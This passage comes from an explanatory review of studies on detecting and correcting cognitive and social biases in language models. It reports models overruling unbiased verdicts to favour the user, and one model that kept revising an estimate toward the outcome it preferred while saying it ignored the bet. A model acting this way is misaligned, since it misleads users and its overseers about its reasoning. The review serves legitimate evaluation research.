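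The average bias towards the user was 16.1 logits for Qwen, which favoured the user in all 60 disputes, and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Qwen's average stayed above 11 whatever the researchers told it. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, its average fell to −5.9, meaning it sided against people because they were the user. This would have been the best result on a test that measured only whether the model had stopped agreeing with users.

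### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor also let both models look up their blinded answers instead of guessing them. They provided a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which cannot see the conversation.

The models did not use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. They almost never called it when told not to discriminate. When they did call it, they often redacted their prompts poorly. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender, but after being told to ignore them, it failed to use gender-neutral pronouns in 33% of its calls, and Qwen failed to in 78%.

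To see what the models would do with a proper blinded answer, the researchers redacted the prompts themselves and showed each model its copy's reply. A copy can answer either way, so they combined the two possibilities. If q is the chance that the copy says yes, the chance of a final yes is

P(yes) = q × P(yes | copy said yes) + (1 − q) × P(yes | copy said no)

For example, suppose the copy says yes 70% of the time. If the model accepts 95% of the copy's yes answers and overrules 10% of its no answers, it will say yes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5% of the time, almost exactly the blinded figure.

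Both models usually followed their copies. Under all three simple instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than their default answers were, with no detectable bias for or against any group. This closeness is partly guaranteed, because a model that repeats the blinded answer must match it. An organisation that can redact its prompts well could use the blinded answer directly. The tool would be more useful where the model has to work out for itself what to leave out, which both models did badly.

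In the disputes, the copies judged between people with neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. The article also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which cannot be an average of those two. The models remained sycophantic, but much less so than with instructions alone.

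Christian and Mazor interpret the difference as knowing sycophancy, since the models had seen an unbiased verdict and still overruled it more often when it went against the user. A simpler explanation is that the models already lean towards the user and treat the copy's verdict as a second opinion. They would then overrule unwelcome verdicts more often without representing their own leaning as a bias. Either way, the overrides show that giving a model the right answer isn't always enough to correct its bias, and they leave a record that an auditor can check.

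### Rewriting the prompt

The largest reported gains from self-debiasing come from methods that change what the model reads before it decides. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) proposed "self-help", in which a model rewrites a biased prompt and then answers the new version. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends this into self-adaptive debiasing. The model splits the prompt into sentences, decides which ones could cause bias, names the kind of bias, and rewrites those sentences. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to change.

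Lyu and colleagues planted sentences that favoured the wrong answer in questions about finance, medicine and law. One said that most people choose that answer, a second said that it is correct for 70% of questions, and a third threatened severe punishment if the model chose the right answer and turned out to be mistaken. In the finance task, the model classified statements from US central bank meetings as favouring tighter or looser monetary policy. The table gives accuracy on that task with several biases planted together.

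| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated prompt | 1.6% | 19.0% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| Warning about bias | 6.2% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-help | 45.6% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Self-adaptive debiasing | 84.8% | 96.0% | 89.8% | 83.2% |

Self-help was less reliable with one bias at a time. It left Llama 3.1 70B less accurate than the untreated prompt did for each of the three biases, and it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 36.8% when the prompt included an appeal to the majority.

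Rewriting the prompt works much like blinding, because the model that makes the decision no longer sees the biasing sentence. The gains show that models can find and remove a sentence such as "most people think the correct answer is Option B", but not that they can resist it while it remains in the prompt. Many biases also don't come from a single sentence that can be removed. Signs of an applicant's gender may appear throughout a letter, and a preference for the first option depends on the order of the list.

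Accuracy also cannot reveal overcorrection in this experiment. The questions had two possible answers and the planted sentences always favoured the wrong one, so a model that always chose the opposite of what the prompt recommended would have scored 100%. Planting sentences that favoured the right answer in half the questions would make overcorrection detectable.

### Biases that instructions reduce or increase

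The effect of a general instruction to be objective depends on the bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. For judgement biases, they used the tests by Malberg and colleagues and defined accuracy as the share of answers that matched the model's blinded answer, given without the bias trigger. But the instruction itself may again account for some of the change.

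| | Without instruction | With instruction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Halo effect | 57.9% | 44.6% | −13.4 |
| Disposition effect | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Telling a model to correct its own bias lowered accuracy by 4.4 points across 30 judgement biases, including hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for rewards that come soon) and the halo effect (letting one good quality influence how other qualities are judged). On questions that invite a stereotype, such instructions raised accuracy by 5.9 points.

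The biggest reported success was on opinion questions, where models tended to choose whichever option came first. A score for independence from position rose by 40.5 points. But in the published example, the version with the instruction also shuffles the options, which can raise the score by itself. The score is 1 − 2|f − 0.5|, where f is how often the model picks the first option. A model that always answers "get better" when asked about living standards scores 0 if that option always comes first, because f is 1. If the option comes first a third of the time, the model scores 0.67, although its opinion hasn't changed.

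Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias without instructions, by changing the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing text. They estimated a direction v from the average difference between activations for prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that warned against it. They then subtracted a multiple of v from the activations h during each answer:

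h′ = h − αv

This technique, called steering, cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, including for the judgement biases that instructions had made worse. Huang and colleagues report that Llama lost almost no ability on 25 other benchmarks, but they tested this with α at 0.1, while Llama's large reductions in bias required an α between 1.6 and 3.0. Qwen lost an average of 19 points on those benchmarks when they steered it against judgement biases.

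The controls raise a bigger doubt, because steering in random directions reduced bias about as much as steering along v. Disturbing the network may therefore lower the bias score without removing anything specific to bias. In an early test, an α of 1.0 or more left the models unable to answer simple questions such as what the capital of France is. So these experiments show that steering can fail in a different way from instructions, but not that it is a better remedy.

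More specific instructions don't reliably solve the problem. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that telling GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore an anchor, or to reflect on their answers, was not enough to stop anchoring. Some of the anchors were useful information, such as last week's lowest share price, so ignoring them completely would not always have been better. Longer reasoning also didn't reliably reduce bias in any model Kraishan tested.

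Newer models also have trouble correcting their bias when told to. For *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) photographed the same $2.43 necklace on a person in formal dress and on the same person in casual clothes in a recycling yard. Claude Fable 5 priced it 3.32 times as high in the formal photograph as in the casual one. Telling the model to disregard clothing and setting reduced the ratio to 2.58. Lee found no reliable reduction in GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 or Kimi K3, but each comparison used only about ten answers per photograph, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

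*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that instructions can work. Models applied written decision rules that made personal stories inadmissible, and adding an emotional story changed their decisions by less than 0.2%. In other studies, people given similar instructions still show effects of 20% to 30%. The models also had to list the facts they had ignored, but removing that requirement made almost no difference. The instructions probably worked because the rules specified how to decide as well as what to ignore. Christian and Mazor's loan and scholarship cases called for a judgement, which left more room for both the original bias and overcorrection.

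### Revising answers and making several estimates

A model can also answer first and correct itself afterwards. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) based the revision on five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model checks its answer for a stereotype, considers why the stereotype may be wrong, and replaces it with a judgement based on evidence. In another, it imagines a person who defies the stereotype. The researchers tested guided revision both alone and combined with training on worked examples. Across five stereotype benchmarks and three models, these two versions had the best average ranks of the methods tested, including eleven from earlier research. Accuracy on reasoning tests did not fall.

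This is good evidence that a definite procedure can improve answers on such benchmarks, and all five methods gave similar results. But two of the benchmarks ask a model to choose between a stereotyped sentence and an alternative, with an ideal score of 50%. A model that chose at random would get a perfect score, and so would one that always chose the stereotype for some groups and the alternative for others, if those choices balanced out. Raj and colleagues did not compare revised answers with blinded ones, so we can't tell whether the models corrected their bias in each case or made errors that balanced out.

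Asking for several estimates is another way to make a model reconsider. The idea comes from research on people, whose errors partly cancel when they guess twice and average the guesses. Jhang asked for five estimates y in a single reply, each with a weight w, and averaged them:

ȳ = Σ w(i) × y(i), with the weights adding up to 1

In one example, the model estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The model wrote these five numbers one after another in the same reply, so they are not independent guesses and may all share the same error.

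Jhang planned 45 tests before collecting the data, and 11 held up. Not all of them concerned the five-estimate format. Only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. After gpt-oss-120B had been told that an outcome had occurred, asking it for five estimates of the outcome's probability increased its error by about 10 percentage points. The same format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

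Results for anchoring also differed between models. On an index where 1 means that estimates move as far as the anchor does, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.34 with five estimates, while gpt-oss-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These results are descriptive and were not part of the planned tests. A follow-up experiment suggests that the format can do harm because asking for weights changes the estimates themselves. Asking for weights increased three kinds of error by 2 to 4 points, but using the weights in the average instead of counting all the estimates equally changed the errors by less than 0.1.

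### "Could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes a simpler request, based on evidence that people make better decisions after considering why they might be mistaken. Hills gave ChatGPT-4o a word-association task from Bai and colleagues, in which the model had to assign each of 14 words to either Sara or John. It gave Sara all seven words about home and family and John all seven about work, for the maximum score of 1 on the association measure described earlier.

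Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?" The model replied that its answer had followed traditional gender stereotypes, and offered to revise the list. In another example, the model answered a medical question about an invented disease, and pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional only after Hills asked the same question. In a third, it described the theory that too much choice makes people unhappy, and again mentioned the evidence against it only after being asked. Hills ran each example more than ten times and got similar replies.

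These replies can help a person who reads them, which is Hills's main aim. They also show that the model had relevant information it left out of its first answer. But Hills did not measure whether the model's later decisions changed. In the word list demonstration, the model gave a new explanation and offered to revise the list, but left it unchanged.

The admission is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. The question prompts the model to look for faults, and a model trained on text about gender stereotypes can recognise one in anyone's list. Hills notes that repeating the question eventually leads ChatGPT to name omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction, among many other biases. A list that long will often include the right bias by chance. To test whether the question detects bias, researchers would have to ask it after unbiased answers as well and see whether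 the model reports bias just as often.

To test whether the model's decision changes after the admission, the researchers could also ask it to divide a leadership role and a support role between Sara and John, then compare its choice with the one it makes for two people without names. Giving Sara the leadership role every time would be an overcorrection, even if the model's explanation made sound points about stereotypes.

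Lee comes closest to pairing a model's admission of bias with a measurement of that bias. After revealing the necklace's true price, Lee asked whether different clothes would have changed the estimate. Claude Fable 5 said yes in all 24 conversations, and GPT-5.6 said yes in 69% of 62. Claude was correct, as its prices depended heavily on the setting. In separate conversations, Lee told Claude in advance to disregard clothing and setting, but it still priced the necklace more than two and a half times as high in the formal photograph.

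## Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

A user can let a model think for longer instead of telling it what to correct. With some models, the user can limit the reasoning trace to a set number of tokens (word fragments). Longer traces help with mathematics and code, where a model can find and fix a wrong step.

In dual-process theories from psychology, errors such as anchoring and framing come from fast, associative thinking, which slower deliberation can override. If a reasoning trace works like deliberation, bias should shrink as the trace gets longer.

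### A test with measured amounts of reasoning

Kraishan tested this prediction on 30 managerial scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. In each of four model families, the study compared answers given with and without reasoning. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, it used the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so each was compared with a separately trained model from the same family.

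Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, then recorded how many tokens each call used. Of the 12,350 calls, 1,300 were unusable because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even at a limit of zero. The table gives average tokens per call.

| Requested limit | 0 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
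| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's reasoning grew steadily with the limit. GPT-5.1 wrote about a paragraph at every setting above zero, and the other two models often did not keep to the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore measured the amount of reasoning by the tokens each model actually used. The requested limits would have suggested that GPT-5.1's bias stayed the same with eight times as much reasoning, when the model had not reasoned any longer.

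The reasoning models' bias scores were slightly larger in magnitude than their comparators' in all four families, by 0.031 on average (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157). This difference is too uncertain to show that reasoning increases bias, but any average reduction is probably small. The largest within the interval is 0.010, compared with typical scores between 0.24 and 0.30.

Kraishan also estimated how much each model's bias changed with every doubling of its reasoning length. No model's bias fell reliably. Claude provides the cleanest evidence, since the same model went from no reasoning to several hundred tokens. Its estimated change in bias was close to zero (+0.003 per doubling, p = .259).

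The result for Qwen3 is much less informative. One analysis gave a slope of −0.066 per doubling (p = .213). Over the range from 534 to 3,440 tokens, that would reduce the bias score by about 0.18, more than half its average. A second analysis of the same data gave a slightly positive slope. These results neither establish nor rule out a large benefit for Qwen3. Kraishan has no data on averages above about 3,400 tokens.

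DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely determined the length of their own reasoning traces, so a long trace could also be a result of bias. *The First Impression Problem* reports that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they read a question, and reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with that guess. Comparing long traces with short ones then mixes the effect of longer reasoning with the effect of whatever made it longer.

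### Which way the biases ran

The next table gives Kraishan's average bias scores across all models and settings. A positive score is a shift in the same direction as the human bias, and the p-values are adjusted for testing six biases.

| | Average score | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
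| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | .256 |

Anchoring ran in the human direction in all seven models. Framing, escalation of commitment, confirmation bias and loss aversion ran in the opposite direction in all seven, but only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. With five items per bias, a t-value must exceed 2.78 in magnitude to reach the 5% level, even before any adjustment. Escalation of commitment, at −2.79, only just passed that unadjusted threshold.

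Kraishan argues that the choice of items alone would not produce the same sign in seven models. This argument is weaker than it seems because all seven answered the same five items. If those items were unusual, similarly trained models could all show the same sign.

Kraishan notes that someone who maximised expected value would show the same reversal on the loss-aversion choices. If so, the two versions of a scenario must differ in something relevant to the decision, and the large negative score may reflect sound reasoning instead of bias.

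As Claude and GPT-5.1 wrote more reasoning, their signed scores moved further from the direction of human bias, by about 0.06 for Claude between no reasoning and 800 tokens. In a study that counted only human-like errors, such a shift could look like an improvement. For example, Knipper and colleagues found two reasoning models more resistant to framing, but Kraishan points out that this result is compatible with a reversed framing effect.

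Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering had a more consistent effect on anchoring than extra reasoning did. In Kraishan's test, this instruction lowered anchoring on all five items, by 0.015 on average (p = .057), or about 9% of the effect. A test with five items could hardly have produced a clearer result, since a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = .0625 even when all five move the same way. The instruction appeared only in the prompts with an anchor, so the comparison can't separate its effect on anchoring from any general effect on the answers.

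### Anchoring on factual questions

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about reasoning. Their SynAnchors dataset has 100 questions. In 60, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor (for example, whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords) and then estimates the quantity. The other 40 begin with an unrelated number. In one, the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then estimates what a pelican weighs.

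The researchers counted a question as anchored if the shift was both statistically detectable and large. For the first kind of question, the estimates had to move at least 40% as far as the anchors did. For the second, they had to change by more than 20% on average. Two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions, at 22% for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o had 27%, and eight smaller models had between 35% and 61%.

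These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because neither reasoning model was compared with a matched non-reasoning version. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o is about two questions in a hundred. Unrelated numbers anchored DeepSeek-R1 slightly more often than they anchored GPT-4o (15% against 13%).

A better comparison comes from a prompt that made two ordinary models reason by setting a standard for the answer before giving it. The prompt lowered the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 43% to 35% on the higher-or-lower questions but rose from 35% to 50% on those with unrelated numbers, so the total barely changed.

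Huang and colleagues also report that the anchor was mentioned less often in DeepSeek-R1's traces on questions where it had little effect. This correlation does not show that mentioning the anchor causes anchoring, because an anchor that looks informative is more likely both to be mentioned and to influence the answer. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Kraishan's finding that restating the numbers helped slightly.

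### Stereotyped associations

Reasoning reduces bias most clearly on the word-association test by Bai and colleagues, in which a model assigns one of two group labels to each word in a list. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 is the maximum.

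| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The strongest evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias comes from Claude, whose bias fell by more than two-thirds after a change of setting. The OpenAI row is weaker evidence because it compares two different models. Reasoning made no detectable difference to bias in Gemini or Llama, and *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* also found no significant reduction across ten models.

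Apsel and Jones then tested whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. They used words such as "restore" and "cause", which people rate as neutral but which usually appear alongside positive or negative words. The models associated these words with pleasant or unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce the effect.

This is evidence against the idea that deliberation generally overrides intuition. Apsel and Jones suggest instead that reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in training, which include rejecting stereotypes but don't cover the word "cause". The differences between stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning had its largest effect on associations between race and guilt, a widely condemned stereotype, and almost none on skin-tone words such as "dark", which have many innocent uses.

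In a similar test, Lee and Lai's *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025) gave five models a sorting rule that either followed a stereotype (men go with career) or went against it (men go with family), and asked where a name such as Steve belonged. Since the rule determined the answer, the study compared how many tokens the models used to reach it, rather than the answers themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the stereotype. Three other models usually showed the same pattern, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed it for race and gender.

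The extra tokens show that stereotypes can affect the length of a trace, which is another reason not to treat length as an independent variable. They don't show that the models' answers were biased, or that reasoning made them fairer. The refusals are closer to a behavioural bias. The sorting rule went against the stereotype in 85% of the cases where o3-mini refused to sort a name, and followed it in 84% of the cases where Claude refused.

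### Decisions about matched individuals

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, found that reasoning increased how often models made different predictions for two people who differed only in sex or race. They gave three open reasoning models the records of such pairs, using datasets on income, reoffending and credit default, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction about each person. They tested each model with reasoning on and off, inserting an empty reasoning block to switch it off. The table counts pairs across all models and datasets.

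| | Same prediction with reasoning | Different predictions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different predictions without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 disagreements between twins and created 3,508, which raised the share of pairs with different predictions from 1.7% to 8.6%. To see how this happened, Pan and colleagues cut each trace into ten equal parts and made the model answer after each one. The gap between the twins' predictions tended to grow as the reasoning went on. Typically, one twin's prediction stayed the same while the other's drifted to the opposite answer.

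The gap between whole groups hardly changed, moving by at most 3.5 percentage points. It widened in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, narrowed in four and stayed about the same in one. Many of the new disagreements therefore probably favoured opposite groups and cancelled out.

That makes them weak evidence of a systematic bias. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the differences didn't come from random sampling, but changing one word can still alter the rest of a long reasoning trace. Making an equally small edit unrelated to sex or race would show how much of the effect is general instability. Still, a prediction that changes with a person's sex is unfair to that person, even if the errors balance out across the group.

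### How the findings fit together

Reasoning seems to help most when the model can find a principle that settles the answer. For example, a model that recognises a stereotype test can split the labels evenly. No such principle determines whether a manager should allocate 40% or 60% of a budget, and a model can argue reasonably for either. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits Claude's large improvement on stereotypes and the persistence of anchoring in Kraishan's scenarios.

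Further reasoning can even give a model more chances to reach the answer it prefers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user had promised to donate to a good cause or a bad one, depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one example, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, repeatedly saying that it was ignoring the bet. Each revision rested on a plausible assumption about giraffes, so a reader could easily accept the final number as careful work.

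Some other evidence that reasoning entrenches errors is weaker. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17% at high effort. The researchers see this as a sign of confirmation bias. But longer traces alone could produce the same change, because a wrong answer at token 100 is halfway through a 200-token trace and a tenth of the way through a 1,000-token one.

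*BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer reasoning traces and signs of overthinking predicted biased outputs in Qwen3 models. The study did not control trace length, so difficult or sensitive questions could have caused both the long traces and the biased outputs.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears, with reasoning switched on and off. When the models explained before choosing, the estimated bias of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63 and that of Qwen3 8B changed from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices more deterministic, which may partly explain why the estimates were larger in magnitude.

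### Correct reasoning followed by a different action

A model may reach the right conclusion in its reasoning trace and still not act on it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. To measure it, they need to check the reasoning and the action separately.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. Pressing the best button so far earns a reasonable reward, but an untried one might be better. A standard algorithm balances the two by giving each button a the score

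U(a) = m(a) + c × √(ln t / N(a))

where m(a) is the button's average reward so far, N(a) is how often the player has pressed it, t is the number of rounds and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player has rarely tried. The algorithm presses the button with the highest score, starting with any that are untried.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the same top button as the real algorithm, which it did 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. The article's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

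By these definitions, the greedy choice differs from the correct one only when the top button is untried, so the gap comes mainly from a failure to explore. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm. Reasoning also helped with exploration. In games with ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried about 65% of them when it reasoned and 25% when it didn't.

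Most business decisions, unlike bandit problems, have no known best action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates 26 weeks in which a model orders stock for an electronics importer. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, produce noisy signs in a weekly report. Each week the model has to write a rationale before it can order. A second model reads only the rationale and lists the problems it mentions, and Deb and Krishnan compare that list with the hidden conditions.

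To judge the orders, Deb and Krishnan calculated what two simple programs would have spent. One restocks to a fixed level and ignores all the signs. The other estimates the hidden conditions from the same reports that the model sees, then picks the cheapest of several actions. The skill score is

skill = (cost of fixed restocking − model's cost) / (cost of fixed restocking − cost of the estimating program)

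so 0 means no better than ignoring the signs and 1 means as good as the estimating program. In one simulation, the programs spent $9,101 and $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, for a score of 562/2,169, or 0.26. The table covers 50 simulations per model. A stockout is a week in which the importer could not meet demand.

| | Hidden problems named | Skill score | Stockouts, problem named | Stockouts, problem missed |
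|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models were about equally good at naming problems, but two would have done better if they had ignored every sign of trouble. The stockout columns alone can't measure this failure. Stockouts were more common when a model had named the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to manage.

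The models sometimes ordered too little stock and sometimes too much. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified port congestion, then stopped ordering by sea because it counted goods stuck behind the blocked port as available stock. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised a two-week canal closure and responded by using air freight, locking in shipping rates for four weeks and ordering far more stock than it needed.

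Deb and Krishnan attribute the low scores to failures of action, since the estimating program receives the same reports as the models. But the program is also given the exact probability that each problem will start, continue or end, while the models get only a verbal description. The models may therefore score lower partly because they lack precise information about how long problems last. Similarly, a model that reports being anchored can still correct its estimate by too much or too little.

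## Planted tendencies and training for accurate self-report

A model that correctly reports a bias may only be repeating what it has read about language models. Researchers can rule this out by planting a tendency. They fine-tune a model (train it further on a fairly small set of examples) until it behaves in a way they have chosen, without ever describing that behaviour to it. They then know which tendency the model has, and if they picked it at random, the model can't have read about it.

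### Describing a learned behaviour

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller but certain reward, and then asked the models about it in a prompt that contained no examples. A model trained to gamble described its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries as "risk-seeking". Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game in which they had to get someone to say a secret word.

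Researchers disagree about whether a model needs privileged access to its own internals to give such answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it does. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) are more cautious, pointing out that the training on risky choices may also have taught the model to call itself risk-seeking.

A very small change to the network is enough to produce the effect, as Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found. They used adapters, which leave a layer's original weight matrix W alone and add the product of two thin matrices:

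h = (W + (α/r) × BA) x

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, and the rank r sets their smaller dimension. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, ordinary training would adjust 16 million numbers, while training a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,000. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the planted behaviour.

| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
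|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapters in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One vector added to the activations | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they are slightly inflated. Still, a single fixed vector did about as well as the rank-1 adapter. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and using either one to steer the model in the other's setting produced matching answers only 10% to 22% of the time. The models had therefore not acquired a general ability to describe themselves.

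These results favour the cautious explanation. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead a model both to take the gamble and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without the model examining its own behaviour. The generic-subject control could test this, because such a model should also describe AI assistants in general as risk-seeking. Bozoukov and colleagues do not report that control or any scores for the models before training.

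### Stated and fitted weights

A one-word answer leaves little to check, so Plunkett and colleagues planted numbers. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a weight w drawn at random between −100 and 100. The character picked the option with the higher total

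Σ w(i) × o(i)

where o(i) is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. A negative weight on floor area would make Macbeth prefer small flats. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all, without showing them any weights.

Each model then made 50 new choices per character. From these, the researchers estimated the weights it was really using, by fitting

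P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ β(i) × d(i)))

where d(i) is option A's value on attribute i minus option B's, divided by the attribute's range, and β(i) is the fitted weight. In separate conversations, the model saw further pairs of options and stated how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100, without giving its choice. It therefore couldn't work out the weights by looking back at its own decisions. The researchers averaged ten such reports for each character.

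Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Light | Quiet | Walkability | Correlation with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Report A | 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.59 |
| Report B | −40 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.91 |

Suppose flat A is smaller than flat B by half the size range and brighter by a fifth of the brightness range. The sum is (−1.0 × −0.5) + (1.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, which gives a 69% chance of choosing flat A. In Report A, Macbeth is assumed to like space, as most people do. Report B includes the unusual planted preference, and this change of sign raises the correlation from 0.59 to 0.91. The fitted and stated weights are on different scales, so their levels can't be compared.

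The next table gives the actual correlations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fitted weights and the untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fitted weights and the fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody planted, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
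| Preferences nobody planted, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The untrained models' reports hardly correlated with the fitted weights, so common sense about flats and refrigerators can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. This is good evidence that fine-tuning a model on choices alone can enable it to state, in numbers, what drives those choices. Each set of five fitted weights is estimated from 50 choices, so the weights are noisy and the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

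The researchers trained the model's reports by showing it the planted weights of 50 characters as correct answers, tested it on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. They used the planted weights instead of the fitted ones because, with fitted weights, the model could have improved just by learning where it had moved back towards ordinary tastes.

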